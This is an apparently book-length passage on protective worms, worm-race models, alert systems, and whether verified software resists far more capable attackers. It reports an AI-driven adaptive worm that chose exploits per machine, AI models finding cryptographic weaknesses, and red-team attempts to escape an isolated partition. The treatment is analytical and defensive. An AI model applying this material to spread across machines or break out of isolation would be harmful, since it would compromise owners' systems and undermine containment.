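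Suppose the malicious worm starts on one machine and doubles three times, to eight, before a defender releases the protective worm on one machine. If both then spread at the same rate, the malicious worm will still have eight times as many machines when it reaches 800 and the protective worm reaches 100. The protective worm therefore ends with one machine in nine. A protective worm released *d* doublings late ends with a share of 1/(1 + 2ᵈ), so a delay of ten doublings leaves it with about one machine in a thousand.

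Weaver and Ellis found much the same in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released the protective worm once the malicious one had infected 30 machines, or 0.01 percent. In the median of 100 runs, the protective worm saved less than 3 percent of the machines. The equations predict one in 31, or 3.2 percent. At the speeds they chose, the number of infected machines doubles about every 50 seconds at first, so a worm reaches 30 machines in about four minutes. A defender would have to notice the attack and have a working worm ready within that time.

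If both worms start at the same moment, the protective worm saves half the machines on average. But when each starts from a single machine, luck in the first few infections largely decides the result, and the protective worm is as likely to end with a tenth of the machines as with half or nine tenths.

If the malicious worm instead leaves the hole open, the protective worm can take that worm's machines as well as the open ones, so its equation becomes d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(*S* + *I*). It spreads exactly as if the malicious worm did not exist and ends with all the machines. In Weaver and Ellis's setting, it would have 99 percent of them after about 20 minutes, and starting three doublings late would delay this by only two and a half minutes.

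| Which worm closes the hole | Result if the protective worm starts three doublings late |
|---|---|
| Both | The protective worm keeps one machine in nine |
| Only the protective worm | The protective worm takes every machine |
| Only the malicious worm | The malicious worm takes every machine |
| Neither | The protective worm has about one in nine at any time, but machines keep changing hands |

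The first row extends the router example from the start of the argument to many machines. The first party to reach a machine keeps it if each party can lock the other out, but if only one can, that party can arrive last and still end up in control.

Weaver and Ellis wrote in 2006 that attackers normally close the hole they used, which would make the first row typical. Some worms closed it by accident because their attack left the vulnerable program unable to accept more connections. But of the groups that broke into Citrix devices in 2020, only one stood out for blocking the others, so the hole in those devices might often have still been open to a protective worm.

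The model leaves out several things that can change the result:

- **A difference in speed.** If the protective worm searched twice as fast, it would save about 95 percent of the machines in Weaver and Ellis's setting, even after letting the other worm reach 30. They reply that criminals could copy any improvement, so it is safest to assume equal speeds.
- **Other flaws.** A protective worm can displace a worm that has closed its own hole if it knows another way in. Weaver and Ellis doubt that it usually would, because its author would rely mostly on published flaws and the first worm might have patched those too.
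- **Restarts.** If a restart removes both worms, machines change hands but the ratio stays the same on average. If only the protective worm survives, and each machine restarts about once a day, it catches up from one eighth of the other's size in about two days and eventually takes everything.

Hajime's author would therefore have gained more from surviving restarts than from spreading a little faster.

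### Alerts that travel faster than a worm

Defenders can avoid this race by not searching for machines. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge that spreads warnings between computers that have agreed to receive them, and each computer then protects itself.

Some of the computers act as detectors. They run programs that worms might attack and track all the data that arrives from the network. If a program is about to treat some of that data as instructions, the detector stops it and puts the messages responsible into an alert.

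A computer that receives the alert does not have to trust the sender. It replaces the attacker's code in the messages with a harmless test, then replays them to its own copy of the program inside a simulated computer. If the test runs, the program is vulnerable. The computer then works out which features of the messages trigger the flaw and blocks any message that has them. This does not require changing or restarting the program.

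Costa and colleagues tried this on three real worms, with a chain of five computers. With Slammer, the last computer confirmed the alert 79 milliseconds after the worm reached the detector. This took 305 milliseconds with Blaster and about three seconds with CodeRed. Building the filter took up to 3.4 seconds more, during which the computer could suspend the vulnerable program. The filters used at most about 2 percent of the processor's time.

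They also simulated a network of 500,000 computers. With one in a thousand of the computers running the vulnerable program acting as a detector, each of the three worms infected less than 5 percent of the others, even when infected computers flooded the network with false alerts. Once a worm hit a detector, the alert reached nearly every vulnerable computer in about 2.5 seconds.

These figures are plausible. With one detector per thousand computers, a worm that searches at random hits its first detector after reaching about a thousand vulnerable computers, or 1.3 percent of the 75,000 that Slammer infected. The alert then spreads faster than the worm because it follows existing connections, while the worm has to guess addresses. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so it would grow by less than a quarter while the alert was on its way.

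Vigilante did worse in the simulation against a worm eight times as fast as Slammer, or one that started from 10,000 machines at once. Its filters for Blaster and CodeRed would also have missed some altered versions of those worms. More importantly for control, Vigilante helps only computers that joined before the attack and have not yet caught the worm, so it can help incumbents keep their machines but not win any back.

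### The case against protective worms

The security writer Bruce Schneier has opposed protective worms since 2000. In *Benevolent Worms* (2005), he argues that the method of spreading is bad whatever the worm does afterwards. Good software distribution lets people choose what they install, adapts to each machine, records what was installed where and makes it easy to stop or undo an installation. A worm spreads best when it is small, unnoticed and hard to stop, so adding any of these features makes it spread less well.

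Testing is another problem. Schneier writes that a patch that works on one office computer often fails on the next, and that administrators who install software automatically have sometimes wrecked hundreds of machines at once. Administrators can stop an installation when they notice the damage, but someone who has released a worm cannot recall it.

Weaver and Ellis add that a worm's author can't be sure where it will go. A worm restricted to a list of permitted networks could get onto a laptop that its owner then takes into a hospital, where the addresses might look like permitted ones. An ordinary scanning tool given a wrong address checks the wrong machines, but a worm with the same mistake could keep spreading from them.

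A false alarm could also trigger a protective worm. The best detection systems that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. If each alarm automatically released a worm, the defenders could do more damage than the attackers.

Infecting somebody else's computer is also a serious crime in most countries, even with good intentions. A government could authorise a worm at home, but if the worm crossed a border, the other country's law would apply there. Weaver and Ellis think that a country that suffered enough damage might even treat the worm as an act of war.

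They find no case where a worm is the right choice, because someone with legitimate access to a machine can install a program that receives patches, which is safer and usually faster, and someone without that access commits a crime by releasing the worm. They admit that patching programs also fail on already infected machines, since malware often disables them.

### What supporters reply

Rapoza argued in 2003 that people who ignore a patch for months have given up responsibility for their machines, and that their unpatched machines threaten everyone else. Health authorities can quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, and Rapoza thought a trusted security organisation should likewise be able to release protective worms. Experts would review the code, and the worm would limit its own traffic and expire on a set date.

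Rapoza also pointed out that most worms use flaws that have long been public, which gives defenders time to test. This partly answers the objection about speed, because a defender who acts before any malicious worm appears gets the head start. In the model, a protective worm that starts three doublings early ends up on eight of every nine machines. But even a good patch can break a machine that its owner had a reason to leave unpatched.

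When Schneier repeated his argument in 2008, several readers disagreed. One compared an unpatched computer to a fire that its owner won't let the fire brigade put out. The reader also considered a milder comparison, to a pile of old tyres in a front yard, which the authorities must go to court to remove. The reader thought forced patching was a fair compromise because court cases against millions of computer owners would cost far too much.

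A protective worm can harm other people on the network, as the Navy's experience shows, and it can enter machines that no malicious worm would have reached before their owners patched them. Another reader considered neither case when arguing that owners are no worse off because a protective worm can enter only machines that a malicious one could have entered anyway. A third reader kept an old computer with outdated software for testing, and a forced update would have made it useless for that.

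One reader suggested a gentler version that only tells the owner to install a patch. Another replied that a program is a worm only if it infects machines and spreads from them. A warning would leave the choice to the owner, but it would do little to protect a camera that has no screen and whose owner has forgotten about it.

Weaver and Ellis's dilemma is weakest for devices like this. They assume that anyone with legitimate access can install a patching program. But the video recorder that Cao and colleagues examined had no way to update its firmware or set a password for its most powerful account, so even its owner could not repair it permanently. After Mirai's largest attacks, one manufacturer planned to recall 4.3 million cameras from the American market. Cao and colleagues expected few customers to take part, because infected cameras still worked normally.

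They suggested a compromise in which the manufacturer and the customer agree on a time for the customer to restart the device. The restart removes Mirai, and the manufacturer's server immediately enters the clean device and installs a program that closes the services Mirai uses. The program stays in regular contact with the server, which reinstalls it if another restart erases it.

This approach gets the customer's consent and does not spread from device to device, so it avoids most of the objections to a worm. Cao and colleagues built a prototype and found that it protected devices from Mirai. It still requires a manufacturer that remains in business and customers who answer their messages, but restarting a camera is much less trouble for customers than mailing it back.

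### Antibotty networks

In *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*, Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) revived the protective worm in a more local form. They imagine that every computer on a network regularly checks its neighbours for malware and known flaws. A computer that finds a problem can cut the neighbour off from the network, filter its traffic, or enter it through the flaw and patch it before a criminal gets in. They call this an *antibotty* network, from "antibody" and "botnet".

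Such a network would be fast because each computer has few addresses to search. A typical home network has 254 usable addresses, while IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, has about 4.3 billion. At 200 addresses a second, the speed in Weaver and Ellis's simulation, a neighbouring device could check the whole home network in just over a second. A botnet of 40,000 machines scanning at the same speed would take about nine minutes, on average, to reach one particular address. The neighbouring device could therefore usually protect a camera again after each restart before a worm found it.

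Madhavapeddy and colleagues present this as a thought experiment because it could easily do harm. A computer that finds a flawed device nearby may not be able to tell a light bulb from a pacemaker. They propose a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the computers, with several layers of protection. They compare this with the barrier that keeps antibodies out of the brain, where they could do damage.

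Criminals might also join the network to learn new attacks, because an alert like Vigilante's contains the messages that exploit a flaw. Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest encrypting alerts so that only trusted computers can read them. They also suggest making each computer's software slightly different, so that an attack that works on one computer often fails on another.

These safeguards would give the controllers so much power that anyone who took one over could use the network to install software on every vulnerable device nearby. A household with an antibotty network would have to protect its controller as carefully as the internet provider protects the key that signs its routers' updates.

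In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) argued that the idea had become urgent. Hundreds of millions of devices are hard to upgrade and will keep their flaws more or less forever, and AI can now combine several small flaws into a serious attack. The only practical short-term defence Madhavapeddy saw was to have the most capable AI models write "beneficial attacks" that enter old devices and protect them. The models would not need the source code, because they can work directly from the compiled program.

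Madhavapeddy doubts that formal verification will make such worms unnecessary. Even if people prove the core of a system correct, attackers can exploit behavior that was specified less carefully, such as the timing of its responses. Madhavapeddy also does not expect anyone ever to specify and replace every layer of hardware and software. This is a good argument about the world's old devices, but it is weaker for a provider that chooses a small amount of software for its own new routers.

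AI might reduce the testing problem, since a model could try each repair on a copy of the device's software before anyone used it on a real device. But a copy does not show what the device is for or what depends on it. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 essay reports a trial on real networks.

Patching other people's machines is still legally difficult. After the essay appeared, Justin Cormack told Madhavapeddy about the maintainer of a widely used program. Millions of devices still ran an old version with a flaw. The maintainer wanted to patch them and could have done so, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal. Cao and colleagues had raised the same objection to a protective worm run by a government, if neither the user nor the manufacturer consented. Even the American warrants for removing malware did not cover general repairs to the owners' software.

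Someone who runs a home network could probably agree to antibotty protection for the devices they own. Permission is harder to get for a visitor's phone, because its owner may not know that the network will try to enter it. The proposal would also help most with neglected devices, whose owners are the least likely to have given permission.

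## Whether the attacker's intelligence matters against a hardened machine

Every worm, protective or malicious, needs a flaw to get in. The argument's fourth premise is that greater skill doesn't help an attacker who can reach no flaw. If that is true, a router with no reachable flaw will keep out both today's criminals and an AI system far more capable than any person.

A *hardened machine* is one from which somebody has removed either every known route of attack, for example by installing every patch, or every route that a proof covers. The premise that the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter fails for a machine hardened only against known routes, because a cleverer attacker may discover a new one. It is much more plausible for a machine hardened by proof.

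### Why a proof covers the inputs a genius would choose

The proof about the copy routine covered every name a visitor could type. Likewise, a proof that no stranger's message to the settings page can change the router's software covers every such message, including one that only a genius would think of.

Real attackers send many messages and adapt to the replies, so the provider has to prove that the router starts in a safe state, with the provider's software in place and all its checks working. The provider also has to prove that no message can move the router from a safe state to an unsafe one. If both are true, the router stays safe however many messages arrive, and the attacker's strategy affects only which safe states it passes through.

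Some games work the same way. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The second player can always win by taking enough coins after each of the first player's turns to bring the total for the two turns to four, which leaves 16 coins, then 12, 8, 4 and none. A child who knows this rule will beat a brilliant mathematician who has to go first. In chess, people have no such rule, so the stronger player usually wins.

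Someone clever had to discover the rule, and someone has to write the verified software and its proof. After that, the router only has to run the software, just as the child only has to follow the rule.

The comparison is limited because both players in a game must follow its rules. If the mathematician slips an extra coin onto the pile while the child is looking away, the rule no longer guarantees the child a win. Attackers can similarly target something the proof assumes.

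### Three reasons an attack can be hard

If someone has proved that no input can make an attack succeed, a more intelligent attacker gains nothing, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Other proofs limit every attacker to the same small chance of success. If a lock has a random six-digit code and shuts down permanently after three wrong guesses, a burglar has three chances in a million, and no set of three guesses is better than another. Gligor and Woo's test for hidden malware has a limit of this kind.

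An attack may also be hard because it requires solving a mathematical problem that experts believe nobody can solve quickly. Most cryptography depends on such beliefs. In RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes some searching. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the published methods are far too slow to be practical, but nobody has proved that no fast method exists, so one brilliant discovery could break a huge number of keys at once.

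Finally, an attack may be hard only because nobody has found a flaw yet, as with nearly all ordinary software. At a hacking contest in 2024, one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated working exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, as Böhme (2024) recounts in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*. Intelligence helps most reliably in this case, as AI showed in 2026 by finding hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

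An unproved mathematical assumption is still much safer to rely on than an unexamined program. The problem behind RSA can be stated in one sentence, and mathematicians have worked on it in public for decades, whereas few people have read most of the code in a browser. Cryptographers can also add a margin of safety by lengthening keys, while a browser has no single number that can be adjusted to make it safer.

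### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two algorithms, but neither attack affected a system in use.

The more serious attack was against HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a fall from 128 bits to 64 would reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers could compensate by doubling the key size, but that would remove most of the reason for using HAWK, which was its efficiency.

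The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10, 12 or 14. It improved only modestly on work from 2013. The attacker would first have to get somebody to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages with the secret key. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

Green thinks these results differ because people design the two kinds of algorithm differently. AES is a *symmetric* cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Its designers could make it as messy as they liked, so that a more intelligent attacker would find little structure to exploit. Public-key methods such as RSA need a neat mathematical structure that makes a calculation easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for someone who knows a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and too few experts have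 studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist. The attack on HAWK combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and it needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Researchers at both companies found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and patching an existing algorithm's code would not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, which use different mathematics.

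The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. So the public does not know how much weaker the algorithms are, what an attack would cost, or whether anyone else has made the same discoveries.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the attack affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both could be right if the attack works only on elliptic curves or shorter RSA keys, or if it weakens RSA-2048 without making an attack practical.

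The problem's urgency is also unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public, and British officials agree. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, Johnson (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The two companies have also moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the danger seriously.

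### What a broken signature would do to the router

The provider may have proved that the router installs an update only if its signature is valid. But it is an unproved mathematical assumption that only the provider can produce a valid signature. If a rival learned to forge signatures, it could install anything, even though the theorem would still be true.

The provider can send the router an update that replaces the old signature method with a new one, but that update must be signed with the old method. If a rival can forge old signatures before the provider switches, it can install its own software and its own new key, which locks the provider out. If the maker fixed the old method in hardware, the provider may not be able to switch at all.

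A provider that switches to new signatures in time is safe from this attack, because a forged update is useless once the router has stopped accepting the old ones. Secrets are still at risk after a switch, because an adversary can collect encrypted information beforehand and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency warned in December that adversaries are already doing this.

Otto concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can change their cryptography, not by their faith in any one algorithm. This leaves an incumbent with a difficult choice, because a router that can never change its signature check stays vulnerable if someone breaks the mathematics, but one that can change it gives a rival another possible way in. The provider can reduce the danger by requiring two unrelated kinds of signature on every update, so that a rival would have to break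 both.

### Keith Adams on hardness

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, argues that people should discuss the limits of AI in terms of hardness instead of intelligence. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he points out that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Computer scientists do have a precise theory of hardness, which classifies a problem by the work that any method of solving it would need, no matter how clever the method's inventor is.

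One example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It belongs to a group of problems called *NP-complete*, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Adams argues that such problems occur so often that they would limit a superintelligent AI just as they limit people. Engineers who want to restrain AI should therefore base their restraints on hard problems, as cryptographers do.

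It is better to think about the router in terms of what any attacker would have to solve. The provider can work that out, but a future attacker's intelligence is difficult to predict.

Adams's own examples are less secure than that. Adams acknowledges that nobody has proved NP-complete problems are hard (the P versus NP question), but notes that researchers overwhelmingly believe they are. Even a proof would not show that RSA is safe, because finding the primes may be much easier than solving an NP-complete problem.

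A problem can also be hard in general but easy in the cases that matter. *Satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete. Yet *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine. Since the hardware was the same, the speedup came from better ideas.

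Adams also wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI making cryptography useless. The December findings weaken that reassurance but do not refute Adams's main point. The two companies responded by moving to different hard problems, roughly as Adams recommends.

### Skilled attackers against a verified helicopter

DARPA's HACMS project tested whether skilled attackers could break into vehicles that ran verified software. Davidad cited the project as evidence that people can build software without exploitable bugs. According to Fisher and colleagues, the attackers, called the Red Team, had the source code and full knowledge of the design. The Red Team could not touch the vehicles or attack the hardware, which the project assumed to be correct.

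The Red Team included Assured Information Security, a company that regularly carries out classified *penetration tests* (authorised attempts to break in) for the US government. The team began with ordinary vehicles, including a hobbyist's quadcopter, and within six weeks had found serious flaws in all of them. It could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in flight, crash the operator's computer and then take over flying the quadcopter.

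The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the software never misused memory and that it discarded any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The Red Team had another six weeks and the source code again, but could not get in.

The next trial was harder for the defenders. They used the verified kernel seL4 to split the quadcopter's mission computer into two isolated partitions, one for the critical software and the other for Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing set up an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird in a similar way. The Red Team received full administrator rights over the Linux partition, so it could run any program there.

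After six weeks, the team still could not escape from the Linux partition or disrupt either vehicle. Its attack from inside the partition during a quadcopter flight destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter flew on normally. DARPA reports that the team later repeated the attack on Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to break into the quadcopter.

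These results support the fourth premise, but the failures alone show little about much better attackers. Suppose the software had one flaw that would take such a team six weeks to find on average. The team would have about a 37 percent chance of missing it in that time, but an attacker a hundred times as fast would find it in about ten hours on average. The proof about seL4 is the reason to expect that a more capable attacker would also be stuck in the partition. The trials gave some evidence that the proof's assumptions held on real vehicles.

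Tests of compilers show a similar pattern. Csmith, a program that generates random test cases, had found 325 bugs in C compilers by 2011. Fisher and colleagues report that the bugs it found in the verified compiler CompCert were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, Csmith did not find in CompCert the kind of middle-stage errors it had found in every other compiler tested.

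The Red Team's final report was more qualified than DARPA's later description of the system as never successfully hacked. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) praises an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but notes that the vehicles still had vulnerabilities at the end. Testers got an aircraft to leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in. They were also able to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Other weaknesses came from the radio communications, many aspects of which the project had excluded, and from engineers misunderstanding what their tools guaranteed.

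None of these findings contradicts the result about the partition, but these are the places a capable attacker would look. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that formal methods, which include verification, could remove 80 to 90 percent of the American military's cyber vulnerabilities. That would stop many ordinary attackers but might barely hinder a brilliant one.

### An adaptive worm on a vulnerable network

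An attacker's intelligence helps against machines that still have flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to choose a different attack for each machine. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and elsewhere, released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for seven days each time.

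On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It had no help from people and used a freely available model small enough to run on one graphics processor. It attacked three additional machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training. It gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information about the flaws.

The researchers had put at least one exploitable flaw on every machine. They installed no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring, and every machine could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and expect that even basic divisions within the network would greatly limit the worm. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the machines, and did not look for previously unknown flaws.

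The experiment therefore doesn't test the fourth premise, but it shows why a partial lock-out may soon offer much less protection. An intruder who patches only the flaw they used can keep out a worm that exploits only that flaw, but an adaptive worm can look for another way in and keep trying. In the experiment, 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 94 percent of the time. No number of attempts would succeed on a machine with no reachable flaw.

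David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that AI can also help defenders fix the weaknesses such a worm would find (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*). An incumbent gains more by fixing them before the worm arrives than afterwards.

### Going round the proof

The security practitioner who told Darmani that "unhackable" was an oversell thinks a clever attacker would simply avoid whatever people had verified. The practitioner says that skilled penetration testers with a reasonable amount of time and no artificial restrictions almost always achieve their goal, usually full control of an organisation's systems. Two decades of better defences have made such attacks more expensive but hardly less likely to succeed. The testers often find a password in an unprotected file or a setting that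 gives a program too much power.

The practitioner was describing ordinary organisations, which use huge unverified kernels. Someone who can run a program on such a machine can usually find a kernel flaw that gives them control of all of it. The HACMS Red Team started with more access than that and still could not leave its partition. But the practitioner's point about passwords and settings also applies to verified machines, because a proof that only an administrator can change the software does not stop an attacker who has the administrator's password.

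Attackers can also get in through people. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

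The internet provider faces the same danger. It can keep its signing key in a device that signs updates but never reveals the key. An attacker would then have to persuade an employee to sign a malicious update, so the provider might require three employees to approve every update. If an ordinary fraudster can fool any one employee 20 percent of the time, and the three decide independently, the fraudster has a 0.8 percent chance of fooling all three. An extremely persuasive attacker who can fool each employee 90 percent of the time would still have a 73 percent chance. These numbers are invented to illustrate that such safeguards work much better against ordinary attackers than against brilliant ones.

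The provider could make the router reject all updates. Nobody could then trick employees into replacing its software, but the provider could never fix a mistake in it either. Less drastically, the router could require every update to come with a proof that the new software meets a fixed specification. A deceived employee could then approve only software that met it. This protects the router only if the specification rules out everything the attacker wants, and if the provider kept the ability to change the specification, an attacker could trick employees into changing it.

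Suppliers can put malicious code or hardware into a machine before its owner receives it. HACMS tested a modest version of this threat in its last phase. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a camera with preinstalled malware nor a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malware could make Little Bird leave its permitted area. Partitions can thus protect against the supplier of a camera, but not against the supplier of the processor that runs the kernel, because the proof holds only if the processor works correctly.

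HACMS excluded physical attacks because they are much harder to do on many machines at once. A technician with ordinary skills can rewrite the router's storage chip, so greater intelligence gives an attacker little advantage once the case is open. Intelligence matters more for getting someone into the house. But even an attacker who can persuade anyone would need a separate visit for each router, whereas a flaw in the settings page could give access to a million routers in an afternoon.

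### Attacking the assumptions

Böhme argues that we must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, because a proof's model differs from the real machine and, more fundamentally, people may not have thought of every property that matters.

Some flaws are obvious only once someone has found them. In 2018 Google released a tool that let Android users crop pictures, but the part they cropped out stayed in the file. Someone who cropped a photograph to hide a credit card number might have shared the number anyway. Researchers noticed this only in 2023. A proof that the tool displayed the right part of each picture would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had specified that the rest must be deleted.

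People who know which property they want still have to translate it into something a computer can check. "An attacker must not run arbitrary code" might become a list of forbidden requests to the operating system. The attacker can then look for a dangerous request missing from the list. The Spectre attack on processors caused a similar difficulty for seL4, whose developers would need to describe every way a secret could affect timing. Future processors may add more such ways.

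This objection limits the fourth premise but doesn't refute it. A more intelligent attacker can't find an input that violates a correct theorem, but might discover that the theorem doesn't describe the real machine. No one has proved that this discovery is hard. The only reason to think so is that nobody has found a false assumption yet, which is the weakest of the three reasons an attack can be hard.

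The attacker still has far fewer places to look than in an ordinary program, and many of the false assumptions they might find would not let them take control. The cropping mistake, for example, revealed information but did not let anyone install software. Böhme's claim is also about sufficiently large systems, while the provider needs guarantees only for a small kernel, the update program and the start-up code.

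Böhme recommends looking for a counterexample to each security claim, then repairing both the system and the method that missed the problem. An incumbent can use AI to do this, just as an attacker can. But the router has only the protection its incumbent knew how to build at the last update, while attackers continue to learn. An incumbent that never updates the router therefore relies on nobody ever finding a false assumption that matters.

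### Routes of attack on a verified router

The provider can close some routes completely, within the assumptions of a proof, but can only make others more difficult.

| Route of attack | Can the provider close it? | Does intelligence help while it is open? |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious message to the verified software | Yes, with a proof that covers every sequence of messages | Yes, in finding the flaw and writing an exploit |
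| A flaw in unverified software on the router | Yes, if a verified kernel keeps that software away from the update program | Yes, greatly |
| Guessing a long random key | Almost entirely, by making the key long enough | No, if every guess is equally likely to be right |
| Forging a signature by solving the mathematics | Not with certainty, but the provider can change methods or require two | Yes, and one discovery could affect many machines |
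| A missing or mistaken requirement in the specification | Not with certainty, but review and a short specification help | Yes, greatly |
| Hardware that does not match its model | Not with certainty, but simpler hardware and better models help | Yes, in discovering the mismatch |
| A stolen password or signing key | Partly, by keeping keys in devices that never reveal them | Somewhat, although many thefts need only ordinary skill |
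| Deceiving or bribing employees | Partly, or completely by refusing all updates | Yes for deception, less for bribery |
| A malicious supplier | Partly, by isolating components, but not for the processor itself | Yes, in hiding the change |
| Physical access to the router | Partly, with locks, tamper-resistant parts and keys fixed in hardware | A little, since ordinary technicians can do most of the work |
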